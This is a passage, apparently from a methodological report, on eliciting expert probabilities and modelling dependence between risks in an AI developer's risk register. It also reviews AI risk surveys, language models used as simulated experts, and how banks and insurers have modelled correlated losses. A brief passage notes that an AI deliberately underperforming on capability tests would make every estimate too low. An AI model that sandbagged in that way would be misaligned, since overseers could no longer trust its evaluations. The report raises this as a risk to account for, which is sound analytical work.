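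1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies in your range?

Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who do well on a test. The experts first answer questions whose answers only the organisers know. Each expert gets one score for calibration, which measures how well their stated probabilities match how often the events happen, and another for informativeness, which rewards narrow ranges. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, divided by the total for the panel so that the weights add up to 1. Experts whose calibration falls below a cutoff get no weight.

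The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) combines experts' judgments through discussion instead of a formula. The facilitator trains the experts in probability and asks about their evidence and any vested interests. Each expert then gives a minimum, a maximum, a median and quartiles. The group looks at everyone's answers and tries to agree on one distribution. If the experts can't agree, the facilitator asks what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion.

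Suppose three experts end up at 30%, 50% and 80% for the chance of a judgment in a year with an incident. The procedures would combine their answers as follows (the weights for Cooke's model are invented).

| Procedure | How it combines the answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Median of the last round | 50% |
| IDEA | Average with equal weights | 53% |
| Cooke's model | Average with weights of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 | 57% |
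| SHELF | Agreement after discussion | Whatever the group settles on |

Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020), in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, tried two of these procedures on the same panel. Three specialists in motor neurone disease answered ten questions with known answers, first alone and then together under SHELF. On a score that penalises both error and misplaced confidence, where lower is better, SHELF got 34.9, Cooke's model 36.3, a plain average 37.3 and the best single expert 40.2. Cooke's model gave the most accurate central estimates. SHELF had an advantage because the experts were seeing the questions for the second time, and three people are too few to settle which procedure is better.

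The study also shows that a few questions can change the weights greatly. Cooke's model gave one expert no weight, largely because of four questions that asked for a number of patients per 100,000 instead of a percentage. Without those four questions, the same expert would have had the largest weight of the three experts. A risk team should therefore ask all its questions in the same units.

A developer could write test questions about other companies, such as what share of firms that suffered a large data breach faced a lawsuit within a year. These would test how well experts judge how often one event accompanies another, which is the skill needed for the register. But good test questions take time to write, and ten questions may be too few to separate good experts from lucky ones. If the developer has only a handful of people to ask, IDEA or SHELF is probably the better choice.

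### Averaging without breaking the links

Averaging is riskier when the answers depend on each other. Suppose one expert thinks that incidents happen in 2% of years and that there is also a judgment in 90% of those years. Another puts these figures at 18% and 10%. Both therefore believe that the two events coincide in 1.8% of years. If the team averages their answers to each question separately, it gets 10% and 50%, the figures in the example register. Multiplying these gives a joint probability of 5%, nearly three times what either expert believes.

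The team can avoid this by working out each expert's joint probabilities first and then averaging them. Murray and colleagues achieve the same effect by taking all the inputs in each simulated draw from one expert. In this case, the team should also ask what the two experts mean by an incident, because the first seems to be thinking only of disasters.

Averaging experts' joint probabilities can produce dependence that none of them believes in. Suppose one expert puts each of two events at 2%, another puts each at 18%, and both consider the events independent. The averaged joint probability is 1.64%, whereas two independent events at the averaged probability of 10% each would give 1%. The dependence is correct because the team doesn't know which expert is right, and if one event occurred, it would be evidence for the expert who gave both events the higher probability.

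### Asking which events are linked

The team should check the model's arrows with the experts before asking for any numbers. Wilkerson and Smith (2018), in *Customised Structural Elicitation*, recommend this order because people are usually more confident about what affects what than about any figure.

Experts without statistical training tend to look at the arrows in a diagram and overlook the places where there is no arrow. Wilkerson and Smith turn these gaps into plain questions about whether knowing one thing would give the expert new information about another. Their example diagram, about hunger in American neighbourhoods, has no arrow between income and government benefits. Experts who are asked whether knowing a neighbourhood's income would give them any information about its benefits might realise that income determines who is eligible, and add the arrow.

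Two pairs of events in the example register have no arrow between them, so the team would ask two questions:

- Suppose you know that there was an incident this year. Would learning that major customers had left change your estimate of the chance of a judgment?
- Suppose you know whether there was a judgment and whether major customers left. Would learning that there had been an incident change your estimate of the chance that funding fails?

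An expert who answers yes to either question has found a missing arrow or a missing common cause.

### Asking how strong a link is

The most direct approach is to ask experts for a correlation. Clemen, Fischer and Winkler (2000), in *Assessing Dependence*, compared six ways of asking in two experiments. Asking for a correlation was more accurate than the other methods, produced less variable answers, and was less difficult for people. Averaging the results of several methods could also improve accuracy. The finding is more helpful for quantities that vary along a scale, such as height and weight, than for the events in a register. For events, "0.5" could mean a correlation between the events themselves or between the hidden variables of a copula, and few experts without statistical training, such as lawyers, could say which they meant.

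A second approach is to ask for a conditional probability, which can go directly into a network's table. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median specialist put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models reached certain capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Comparing the two figures shows that the specialists thought these capabilities would make such an epidemic about five times as likely.

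The third approach is to ask how often two quantities fall on the same side of their medians. The team might ask the head of legal to imagine a random year and give the chance that legal costs and lost revenue are both above their usual levels or both below them. Unrelated quantities fall on the same side half the time. If the expert's answer is q, and the team uses a Gaussian copula, the hidden correlation is:

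ρ = sin(π × (q − 0.5))

An answer of two in three gives a hidden correlation of 0.5, and three in four gives 0.71. The question is easy to understand, but it doesn't work for rare events, because the median number of incidents in a year is zero. It also can't measure tail dependence, because a Gaussian copula and a t copula with the same hidden correlation give the same answer.

There is little practical guidance on choosing between these approaches. *Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling* (Werner, Bedford and colleagues, 2017) reviewed the research and found extensive advice on eliciting single quantities but very little on eliciting dependence. The software is also limited. *Prior knowledge elicitation* (Mikkola, Martin and colleagues, 2021) notes that some methods can handle only one quantity at a time and that many are too difficult for people who are not statisticians.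 For a register of yes-or-no events, conditional probabilities are the natural choice, since experts can imagine a set of years in which one event happens and count how many also include the other, and the team doesn't have to convert the answers.

### A good question and a bad one

The network needs the probability of a judgment given an incident. A bad way to ask for it would be:

> How likely is it that a serious incident leads to a major legal defeat?

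A better way would be:

> Imagine that in each of 100 years, one of our models contributes to harm so serious that we withdraw it. In how many of those years would a court also order us to pay at least $1 billion, whatever the case was about?

The bad question leaves out the period and both thresholds. It is also unclear whether the expert should assume that an incident has happened. In the example register, the chance that a year has both an incident and a judgment is 5%, while the chance of a judgment in a year with an incident is 50%. An expert could give either number in answer to the question.

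Another problem is that the words "leads to" exclude judgments unrelated to the incident, which the network's table must include. The difference is clearer for customer loss, which has many other causes. If those causes are as common in years with an incident as in other years, an expert who counted only customers lost because of the incident would answer 53% instead of 60%.

Experts also sometimes reverse the two events in a conditional probability. When asked how often customers leave in years with an incident, they may instead estimate how often an incident occurs in years with a customer loss. The first figure is 60% and the second is 30%. The team can't catch this mistake when the two events are an incident and a judgment, because these are equally common in the register and both answers are 50%. Describing the 100 imagined years before asking the question makes the mistake less likely,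 because it establishes which event has already happened.

### Checking that the answers fit together

People can answer each question sensibly and still give answers that cannot all be true at once. Three checks will find most of these contradictions.

- The conditional probabilities must reproduce the marginal one. If the lawyers expect a judgment in 50% of years with an incident and 8% of years without one, the overall chance is 12.2%, not the register's 10%.
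- Both directions must give the same joint probability. Suppose the head of sales says that half of all customer losses come in years with an incident. That would put both events in 50% × 20% = 10% of years, so every incident would have to come with a customer loss. The 60% already in the table contradicts this.
- Two events can't coincide more often than the rarer one happens, so the chance of a funding failure in a year with an incident can't be above 50%.

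When a check fails, the team should take the contradiction back to the experts and let them decide which answer to change. Williams and colleagues built this step into their study. Their software used each doctor's answers to calculate a figure the doctor had not been asked for, the share of patients whom the standard test would miss at first and detect six months later. It also drew 100 imaginary patients, coloured by test result. A doctor who thought the share looked wrong could see which answers would raise or lower it.

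A risk team could present the example network as a thousand imagined years. Incidents happen in 100 of them. Of those 100 years, 50 also include a judgment and 60 include a customer loss. A judgment and a customer loss both happen in 38 of the thousand years, and funding also fails in 19 of those 38. A finance director who has never thought about joint probabilities may still have a view on whether 19 is too many.

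Passing the checks doesn't make the answers right. A register that treats all four risks as independent passes every one of them.

### What researchers have asked about AI

The methodology behind Murray and colleagues' cyberattack networks is the most detailed attempt to use elicitation in a model of AI risk. Its six steps are to choose scenarios, break each one into quantities, estimate those quantities without AI, choose tests of AI capability, ask experts how an AI at each level of performance on those tests would change the quantities, and combine the answers by simulation. In the first step, they combined types of attacker, target and method into 560 possible cyberattacks, then narrowed these using plausibility and historical data.

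Murray and colleagues asked cybersecurity experts for conditional probabilities. The experts had to assume that a given test task was the hardest one the AI could reliably solve, then estimate the chance that attackers with access to that AI would succeed at a given step. For the one scenario that people estimated, each expert had to give about 50 such estimates, each with a range and reasons, and then revise them. Of the 43 experts approached, nine agreed to take part.

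They also tested whether a reviewer would notice false probabilities. They gave a cybersecurity expert a scenario with twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified, and warned him that some might be false. He objected to all three. For one step, they had changed 50% to 85%, and he suggested 60%. The result is mildly reassuring, but he knew to look for errors, and he called two of the false figures only "a little high".

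Murray and colleagues handle dependence mainly by making each question conditional on the previous step and on the AI's capability. Where several quantities share a cause, such as the attacker's skill, the method can give them a common parent in the network. They mention copulas for cases where nobody can identify the cause, but left them out for simplicity. They did not ask how the number of attackers depends on the chance of success, although they expect easier attacks to attract more attackers. A developer that copied the method would have a similar gap if it never asked how a court judgment changes the chance that funding fails.

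They also describe a common cause that could affect every estimate. All their models rely on tests of what an AI can do. If testers fail to bring out the AI's full abilities, or the AI deliberately underperforms, every estimate will be too low.

Other researchers have surveyed many more experts but left out dependence. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran a three-round Delphi study with 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed every round. For each of 24 risks, experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. The top level, "catastrophic", meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Assuming companies and governments took no further precautions, experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching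 that level. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities.

The researchers did not ask how the risks depend on each other. They warn readers not to infer the chance of at least one catastrophe, because they did not assess it and the outcomes are probably correlated. The omission matters because 18 risks with a 10% chance each would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe if they were independent, but only 10% if they always occurred together.

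The survey's answers can't show how the risks depend on one another. Most experts rated only the risks in their own field, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. Even where the same people rated two risks, a correlation between their ratings would show only that people who worry about one tend to worry about the other. The list also mixes causes with effects. It includes competition between developers, which the study describes as raising the chance that they release unsafe systems, alongside harms that such systems might cause. Asking about every pair of risks would have added 276 questions to a long survey. A shorter option would have been to ask each expert which three risks a given catastrophe would make more likely.

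The experts in the study rated developers as moderately to highly vulnerable to most of the 24 risks, because of lawsuits, regulation and damage to their reputations. They therefore expected harm to society to harm developers too. A developer can include this link in its own register, though the study doesn't estimate how often one leads to the other.

### Language models as stand-in experts

Because human panels are slow and expensive, several researchers have tried replacing them with language models. Lorenz and Fritz run a whole Delphi study this way. They tell five copies of a model how the process works and what kind of expert to play, such as a malware analyst or a compliance officer, then give them the evidence and ask each for an estimate, a range and reasons. Another copy summarises the five answers without naming the experts, and the five then revise their answers. In their prompt,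 Murray and colleagues also tell the model that it has been overconfident in the past and ask it to criticise its first answer before giving a final one.

Lorenz and Fritz tested their simulated panels on questions with known answers. They gave a panel the scores of various AI agents on hacking tests and asked it to predict a missing score. Predictions from panels based on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, two models from 2025, were off by about 5 or 6 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the average of the other agents' scores. When the researchers hid the names of the agents and the tests, the predictions became useless on two of the three tests, so the predictions had relied on the models' prior knowledge of the agents.

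Comparisons with people gave mixed results:

- On the chance that criminals could develop malware with an AI's help, two human panels differed from each other by 16.6 points on average. GPT-5.1 differed from the first human panel by 5.0 points and Claude Opus 4.1 by 12.8.
- In Murray and colleagues' ransomware scenario, the model's estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower.
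- On how much melting ice sheets would raise the sea by 2050 under strong warming, both models' median estimates were about half the human one.

Simulated experts also agree with each other too much. In Lorenz and Fritz's reproduction of a ransomware study, different characters played by one model were 2.4 points apart in the first round and only 0.5 apart after seeing the summary, while the same character played by different models stayed more than 4 points apart. Five characters played by one model are therefore closer to one expert than to five, and a team that wants a second opinion would do better to use a second model. In the hacking tests, the simulated experts' ranges contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the test.

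Using AI systems to estimate the risks from AI systems is circular. A model has been trained on much of the same writing that human experts have read, possibly including their published estimates, so its agreement with them is only weak evidence that they are right. The problem is worse when a developer uses its own model. A flaw that made the model more likely to cause an incident could also lower its estimate of that risk, so the register would understate the risk when it was greatest.

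Lorenz and Fritz's tests suggest that researchers can check a model's accuracy rather than take it on trust, by asking it questions with known answers and seeing whether it responds sensibly to new evidence. The studies they used for the malware and ransomware comparisons came out after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised those answers. These tests are useful evidence, but predicting hacking scores is very different from predicting what investors will do after a lawsuit, and none of the tests covered the dependence between a company's risks. A developer should at least use another company's model alongside its own.

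The safest use of simulated experts is to test questions before putting them to human experts. In the ransomware study that Lorenz and Fritz reproduced, the briefing said that 30% of victims pay and that those who pay hand over $550,000. When asked about the size of the ransom, most of the simulated experts started from the product of the two figures, $165,000, instead of $550,000. The models' written reasoning showed the ambiguity, and rewording the question removed most of the gap between their estimates and the human ones. A risk team could find similar faults in its own questions in an afternoon.

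### Dividing the questions between departments

Probably nobody can judge all four kinds of risk. Murray and colleagues found it hard to recruit people who understood both AI and cybersecurity, and a developer's register also requires predicting what courts, customers and investors will do. The team therefore has to divide up the questions, which it can do by event. The people who know each event best estimate its probability given the events that lead to it in the network.

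| Event | Who answers | Situations to consider |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | Safety engineers | Any year |
| Judgment | Lawyers | With an incident; without one |
| Customer loss | Sales staff | With an incident; without one |
| Funding failure | Finance staff and investors | Judgment and customer loss; judgment only; customer loss only; neither |

This makes nine questions, and nobody has to answer more than four. The lawyers only need to know what courts would do after an incident, not how likely one is.

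Links can still disappear if the departments imagine different incidents. Suppose half of all incidents are moderate and half are severe. A court judgment follows 20% of moderate incidents and 80% of severe ones, and customers leave after 30% of moderate incidents and 90% of severe ones. The lawyers correctly report an average of 50% and the sales staff an average of 60%. Multiplying these gives a 30% chance that an incident brings both, but the true figure is 39% because severe incidents tend to cause both. Using the true figure raises the chance of a $35 billion year from 1.9% to 2.3%.

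To prevent this, the engineers can write a one-page description of a moderate incident and another of a severe one, and every department can answer for both, which adds only three questions. Murray and colleagues also warn that when experts picture different mechanisms, their combined estimates may describe a scenario that couldn't happen.

Questions about missing arrows involve more than one department. For example, both legal and sales have a stake in whether customers leaving would change the lawyers' view of a case. The team should therefore bring everyone together at least once. The thousand imagined years are a good basis for that meeting because they let each group see what its answers imply for the others.

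The facilitator should also ask experts about their interests, as SHELF requires. A finance director who is raising money has an incentive to understate the chance of failure, which is one reason to ask investors too. Lawyers may be reluctant to write down the chance of losing a case, because the other side might demand to see it. The team should agree with them beforehand how to record and protect those estimates. Otherwise, the register may include a legal estimate that nobody in the legal department believes.

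## What few experts and few events can support

However well a developer divides up the questions, it has only a handful of people to ask and a few years of records to check their answers against. That is enough for a risk team to estimate roughly how strong one or two links between risks are, but not to measure every link in a long register.

### How many numbers dependence requires

Each new risk adds one marginal probability to the register and a possible link with every risk already there. A register of n risks has n × (n − 1) ÷ 2 pairs, which is 6 for the example register, 45 for ten risks and 190 for twenty. The table shows how many numbers the team has to find for each method, in addition to the marginal probabilities.

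| Method | 4 risks | 10 risks | 20 risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every combination of events | 11 | 1,013 | 1,048,555 |
| A correlation for every pair | 6 | 45 | 190 |
| A network with up to two causes per event | 7 | 25 | 55 |
| One loading per risk on a common factor | 4 | 10 | 20 |
| One hidden correlation for all pairs | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The network row gives the maximum that such a network could need. The example network needs only five because funding failure is its only event with two causes.

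If five experts each answer 50 questions, about as many as Murray and colleagues asked of their cybersecurity experts, the team gets 250 answers. That is five or six answers per pair if the register has ten risks, but little more than one if it has twenty. This assumes every expert can judge every pair, but few people know enough about both lawsuits and chip supply to say how often problems with the two occur together.

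### Five opinions on one link

Suppose five lawyers estimate the chance of a judgment in a year with an incident, and their answers are 20%, 30%, 50%, 60% and 90%. The average is 50%, the figure already in the example network. To see how far to trust it, the team can treat the five as a random sample of all the lawyers it might have asked, and calculate a 95% interval:

1. The standard deviation of the five answers is 27.4 percentage points.
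2. Dividing by √5 gives the standard error of the average, 12.2 points.
3. With five answers, a 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors either side of the average, which is 34 points.

The interval therefore runs from 16%, at which an incident hardly affects the chance of a judgment, to 84%, at which an incident makes a judgment very likely.

The team can then run the network with these figures. To keep the register's marginal probabilities fixed, it also has to adjust the chance of a judgment in years without an incident and the chance of funding failure when neither of its causes occurs. Everything else stays the same.

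| | Judgment, given incident | Judgment, given no incident | Chance of losing $35bn or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low end of the interval | 16% | 9.3% | 1.1% |
| Lawyer A | 20% | 8.9% | 1.2% |
| Lawyer B | 30% | 7.8% | 1.4% |
| Lawyer C, and the average | 50% | 5.6% | 1.9% |
| Lawyer D | 60% | 4.4% | 2.1% |
| High end of the interval | 84% | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Lawyer E | 90% | 1.1% | 2.8% |

Across the interval, the chance of a $35 billion year ranges from 1.1% to 2.6%. Even the low end is eleven times the 0.1% that the team would get by assuming independence. The team can tell the company's directors that 0.1% is much too low, but not whether the right figure is closer to 1% or 3%.

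The conclusion that the chance of a $35 billion year is well above 0.1% depends little on the lawyers' estimate. Even if incidents had no effect on judgments, the network would give 1.0%, because it assumes a 50% chance of funding failure after a judgment and a customer loss. That 50% is also a guess. If it were 20% and the lawyers' figure were at the low end of its interval, the chance of a $35 billion year would be 0.5%. At the high end of the lawyers' interval, the chance of funding failure after both events could be at most 58%, because anything higher would push funding failure above its marginal probability of 5%. With that maximum, the chance of a $35 billion year would be 3.1%. Varying both entries therefore gives a range of 0.5% to 3.1%.

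Asking more people would narrow the interval if their answers were independent. Twenty lawyers whose answers varied as much as those of these five would give an interval from 37% to 63%, and a chance of a $35 billion year between 1.6% and 2.2%.

### Why the true range is wider

Five lawyers who work for the same developer, or for the law firms it pays, are not a random sample, because the team picked them and only those willing to answer took part. They have also read about the same few lawsuits and incidents. Jackson and colleagues observe in their September 2026 workshop report that experts struggle to give informed judgments without earlier data to calibrate on. When such data is scarce, the experts all rely on the same few cases.

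Shared sources make the interval too narrow in two ways. An error that all five lawyers make doesn't average out, and it doesn't show up in the spread of their answers either, because it moves all of them in the same direction. If r is the correlation between any two lawyers' errors and n is the number of lawyers, the interval should be wider by a factor of:

√((1 + (n − 1) × r) ÷ (1 − r))

For five lawyers, a correlation of just 0.2 widens the margin by a factor of 1.5, from 34 points to 51, so the interval covers the whole scale from 0% to 100%. Nobody can measure this correlation from one question, because a panel that shares a large error looks the same as one that agrees for good reasons.

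The calculation also holds the marginal probabilities fixed, although they are estimates too. If funding failed in 2% of years instead of 5%, the chance of a $35 billion year could not exceed 2%, whatever the lawyers thought about judgments. The interval also covers only the uncertainty in the lawyers' average opinion, and even the average of a thousand lawyers could be wrong if none of them had seen a court rule on a frontier model.

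The five answers still show that informed people think an incident makes a judgment more likely, though they disagree a lot about how much. A team that reports "1.9%" without the range hides this disagreement, which the company's directors would probably want to know about.

### What past years can show

Records would be better evidence than opinions if there were enough of them. Suppose a team collects 20 developer-years of records, such as four years from each of five companies. If incidents and judgments are independent, they coincide in 1% of years, and the chance that they never coincide in 20 developer-years is 0.99²⁰, or 82%. In the network, they coincide in 5% of years, and the chance falls to 0.95²⁰, or 36%.

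| Years with both an incident and a judgment, out of 20 | If independent | In the network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 36% |
| One | 16.5% | 38% |
| Two or more | 1.7% | 26% |

A record with no coincidences is only weak evidence for independence. It is 2.3 times as likely under independence as in the network, so someone who initially thought the two equally likely would then give independence a 70% chance. A single coincidence would be equally weak evidence for the network. Two or more would be strong evidence for it, since they are about 16 times as likely there, but a team would have only a one-in-four chance of seeing them even if the network were exactly right.

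If the network is right, a record with no coincidences would become less than 5% likely after 59 developer-years. A record without the combination of judgment, customer loss and funding failure that makes up a $35 billion year would take 158 developer-years to become that unlikely. Five companies would need about 12 years to accumulate 59 developer-years and about 32 to accumulate 158, and by then the models, laws and investors would all be different.

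These figures are also optimistic, because they count every developer-year as separate evidence. If a market fall or a new law affects all five companies at once, 20 developer-years may contain little more information than four calendar years. The records are poor too. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop complained that developers publicise their successes and not their failures, and that sources differ widely on how much damage an incident did. It is often unclear how far AI was responsible.

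Jackson and colleagues note that nobody can show a risk model is accurate without comparing it with what happened, but the model is meant to help people avoid the events that would allow the comparison. They suggest testing parts of a model instead. For example, a randomised trial can measure how much an AI model helps novice hackers, and researchers can compare the result with the figure in the risk model.

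A developer can't experiment on its investors or the courts, but it can count similar events that are more common. Suppose 20 out of 40 large data breaches at software companies led to a lawsuit within a year. The 95% interval would be about 35% to 65%, less than half as wide as the lawyers' interval. But data breaches differ from serious AI incidents, and most lawsuits don't end in a $1 billion judgment, so the team would have a fairly precise answer to a somewhat different question. The count is still useful, because a lawyer who answered 90% would have to explain why AI incidents are so much more likely to end in a judgment than data breaches are to start a lawsuit.

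### Whether to leave dependence out

With evidence this thin, a team may reasonably ask whether to model dependence at all. Jackson and colleagues think the assumption of independence, which most models of AI risk make, is rarely justified. But they also see a good practical reason to keep models small, since the number of pairs grows so fast. In some cases, they say, modelling the links adds quantities so uncertain that including them defeats the purpose.

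Workshop participants had similar doubts about detailed models in general. When evidence is sparse, noisy or biased, a finer model can give a false sense of accuracy, and its results can change a lot with poorly supported assumptions. A coarser model may be more stable and easier to understand. Participants thought that combining several weak sources of evidence might at least give the right order of magnitude. The workshop concerned harm to society, and its conclusions are the opinions of 22 people, but pairs of risks are counted the same way for a company's own losses.

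The counterargument is that leaving a link out is also an estimate, one that sets the link to zero with complete certainty. A team that assumes independence and multiplies the marginal probabilities gets 0.1% with no range, which looks more precise than "between 1.1% and 2.6%" but is much further from what any of the five lawyers' answers would imply. Touzet and colleagues warn against giving numbers too much weight just because they seem precise, and readers could easily make that mistake with the 0.1% figure.

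Uncertainty about a link doesn't justify moving the estimate towards independence either. In the example, the chance of a $35 billion year rises linearly with the chance of a judgment after an incident, so running the network once for each of the five lawyers and averaging the results gives 1.9%, the same as running it once with their average answer. The lawyers' disagreement widens the range around the estimate but doesn't lower it.

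Each side is right about different links. Including a link is worthwhile when the error in its estimated size is probably smaller than its true size, which is the error from leaving it out. The lawyers think that an incident raises the chance of a judgment from 10% to 50%, an increase of 40 points. The standard error is 12 points, or 18 if the lawyers' errors have a correlation of 0.2, so the link belongs in the model. If they had estimated an increase of only 2 points, from 10% to 12%, with the same standard error, the team would do better to leave the link out.

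Most of the 190 pairs in a twenty-risk register probably resemble the second case. But many weak links can add up, as a hidden correlation of 0.2 for every pair did in the example register. A sensible compromise is to estimate the few strong links individually and cover the rest with a single weak common factor. For a twenty-risk register with the example's four arrows, this requires estimating about six numbers instead of 190.

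The accuracy the team needs also depends on how it will use the result. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model good enough for ranking precautions may not be good enough for enforcing a limit on risk. They add that a model covering only some possible scenarios gives a lower bound on the total risk. A risk register also gives only a lower bound, since nobody can list every event that might harm the company.

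### How banks modelled their operational losses

Banks have already tried to model dependence between rare operational losses, which come from fraud, system failures, lawsuits and similar events rather than from bad loans or falling markets. They had more data than any AI developer has, and regulators checked their work. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank regulation, let banks use their own models to decide how much capital to hold against these losses. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything.

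Under the advanced measurement approach, a bank's capital requirement equalled the output of its own model, provided that its supervisor approved (Basel Committee, *Advanced Measurement Approaches*, 2019). The bank had to hold enough capital to cover its losses in all but the worst year in a thousand, but it needed only five years of its own loss records, or three when it first adopted the approach.

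Most of the work followed a standard recipe, which US regulators describe in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance for Data, Modeling, and Model Risk Management* (2014):

1. Sort past losses into categories, such as fraud in retail banking.
2. For each category, estimate how many losses occur in a year and how large they are.
3. Simulate many years to get a distribution of the yearly total for each category.
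4. Join the categories, usually with a copula, and find the total that the bank would exceed only once in a thousand years.

A bank whose supervisor did not accept its estimates of dependence had to calculate capital separately for each category and add up the results. This is like assuming that every category has its worst year in a thousand at the same time. For the example register, adding up gives $39 billion, the sum of all four losses. If the four risks were independent, the one-in-a-thousand figure would be $34 billion. Banks therefore modelled dependence to reduce their capital, and the weaker the dependence they could show, the less they had to hold. A developer that multiplies its marginal probabilities has instead assumed independence, so modelling dependence makes the bad years look more likely.

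In 2008 the committee asked 42 banks how they did this, and published the answers in the Basel Committee's *Observed range of practice in key elements of Advanced Measurement Approaches (AMA)* (2009). The banks had little in common:

- 29% did not model dependence at all. In Japan the share was six banks out of seven.
- 40% used expert judgment to estimate it, 36% used their own loss records and 17% used other companies' losses. Some used more than one source.
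- 43% used a copula, and most of those chose the Gaussian copula.
- One bank put all its losses in a single category, while four had more than 1,000 categories.

A bank's choice of how many loss categories to use was also an assumption about dependence, because banks generally treated losses within a category as independent of each other. A bank with one category therefore assumed independence between nearly all its losses without entering a correlation, and the committee noted that this tends to produce lower capital. A bank with 1,000 categories had 499,500 pairs whose correlations it needed to estimate, and hardly any losses in most categories. An AI developer makes the same choice when it decides whether to enter "legal" in its register as one line or twelve.

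### What regulators objected to

The basic difficulty was the shortage of yearly data. The Federal Reserve wanted banks to allow at least a year for the effects of dependence to appear, which leaves one observation per category per year. If two categories are unrelated and their yearly totals follow a bell curve, the correlation measured from five years of data has a 95% chance of falling between −0.88 and 0.88. With ten years of data, the range is still −0.63 to 0.63.

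The Federal Reserve also objected that low correlations in the records could be misleading, because the records contained so few very large losses. It considered Gaussian copulas unsuitable because they have no tail dependence. More flexible copulas had wide margins of error, and standard statistical tests often couldn't show which copula fitted better. Banks therefore had to make cautious assumptions. Without strong evidence, they could not assume that a large loss in one category made losses in another less likely. They also could not assume that every pair of categories had the same correlation, because an average might hide much stronger links between the categories that mattered most.

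That last objection also applies to the single common factor. A developer that gives all twenty risks the same hidden correlation of 0.2 may badly understate the link between its main customers and its investors. Giving the few largest risks higher loadings would fix much of this, but would require a few more estimates.

The Federal Reserve also accepted a simpler method that avoids correlations, in which a bank could combine losses with a common trigger and treat them as one event. A developer could likewise use a single line for an incident and everything it sets off, including lawsuits, repairs and fines, as long as it removes those costs from the other lines. This works well for costs that nearly always occur together, but less well for customer loss in the example, because at least half of all customer losses have some other cause.

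Perhaps the most useful principle for AI comes from the Basel Committee's *Operational Risk*, a draft of guidelines that became final in June 2011. The less reliable a bank's model of dependence, the more cautious its assumptions had to be, and a bank that wanted to assume independence across all its losses needed "a very high degree of rigour". Banks therefore had to justify assuming independence, whereas AI risk models usually require justification for assuming dependence. The committee added that supervisors would not accept a high margin of safety as compensation for a fundamentally flawed method. It also warned that experts may find dependence harder to judge than single risks.

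### Why the Basel Committee withdrew the approach

The Basel Committee's *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (March 2016) proposed abolishing the advanced measurement approach for two main reasons. The approach was inherently complex, and banks' methods varied so much that nobody could compare the results, which had damaged confidence in banks' capital figures. Dependence was one of the areas in which the committee had found a wide range of practice in 2008, though the 2016 proposal did not single it out. The models had also performed badly in the financial crisis, which showed that some firms' capital for operational risk was too small to cover their losses, according to PwC's *Operational risk* (2018).

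The abolition became final in December 2017. The Basel Committee's *Minimum capital requirements for operational risk* sets out the replacement, a formula that multiplies an accounting measure of the bank's size by fixed coefficients, then scales the result using the bank's past losses. The formula does not represent dependence between different kinds of loss.

Some researchers questioned the change, including Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues (2016) in *Should the advanced measurement approach be replaced with the standardized measurement approach*. A formula based on size treats two banks with similar accounts and similar past losses alike, even if only one bank's risks would all occur together. *Op risk modelling to survive move to SMA*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, reports that banks planned to reuse their models in the part of the rules where supervisors review a bank's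 own view of its risks.

The banks' experience is therefore a strong argument against letting each company's dependence model determine a legal requirement, and a weaker one against using such a model internally. A developer deciding how much cash to hold doesn't need a figure comparable with a competitor's. But it may share the banks' incentive to favour low estimates of dependence. If a higher estimate forces the finance department to set aside more cash, somebody will argue for a lower one, and with so little evidence it will be hard to prove that person wrong.

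The comparison also understates the developer's difficulty. US rules on operational losses left out revenue that a bank failed to earn, so banks never had to model anything like the loss of customers that accounts for half of the example register's expected loss. They mostly modelled lawsuits, fraud and breakdowns, for which records exist.

### Fixed correlations in EU insurance rules

The EU's rules for insurers, Solvency II, avoid the shortage of data by writing the correlations into the law. An insurer that uses the standard formula works out the capital it needs for each of five groups of risk: market, counterparty default, life, health and non-life insurance. The standard is enough capital for all but one year in 200. The insurer then combines the groups:

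Total = √(sum of ρᵢⱼ × Cᵢ × Cⱼ over every i and j)

Here Cᵢ is the capital for one group, and ρᵢⱼ is the correlation between the losses of two groups, which is 1 when a group is paired with itself. Two groups that each need €100 million in capital would need €141 million together at a correlation of 0, €158 million at 0.25, €173 million at 0.5 and €200 million at 1.

The 2009 directive that created Solvency II sets the correlation at 0.25 for seven of the ten pairs among the five groups, 0.5 for one (default and non-life) and 0 for two (non-life with life, and non-life with health). These round numbers are shared judgments on a three-step scale, not measurements, and every insurer that uses the formula has to accept them. Insurers can apply to use their own models instead, an option that the Basel Committee removed for banks' operational losses.

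Fixed correlations make companies comparable and prevent them from adjusting the numbers in their own favour. But they are wrong for any company whose risks are linked in an unusual way. For example, an insurer that sells both life and property insurance in one earthquake zone faces a higher correlation between the two than the zero set in the directive.

A developer should not copy the formula itself, because it works for losses that roughly follow a bell curve. In the example register, each loss either happens in full or doesn't happen. With a correlation of 0.25 for every pair, the formula gives a one-in-200-year loss of $28 billion, whereas the network gives the full $39 billion. Even when the risks are independent and every correlation is set to 0, the formula gives $23 billion instead of the correct $30 billion.

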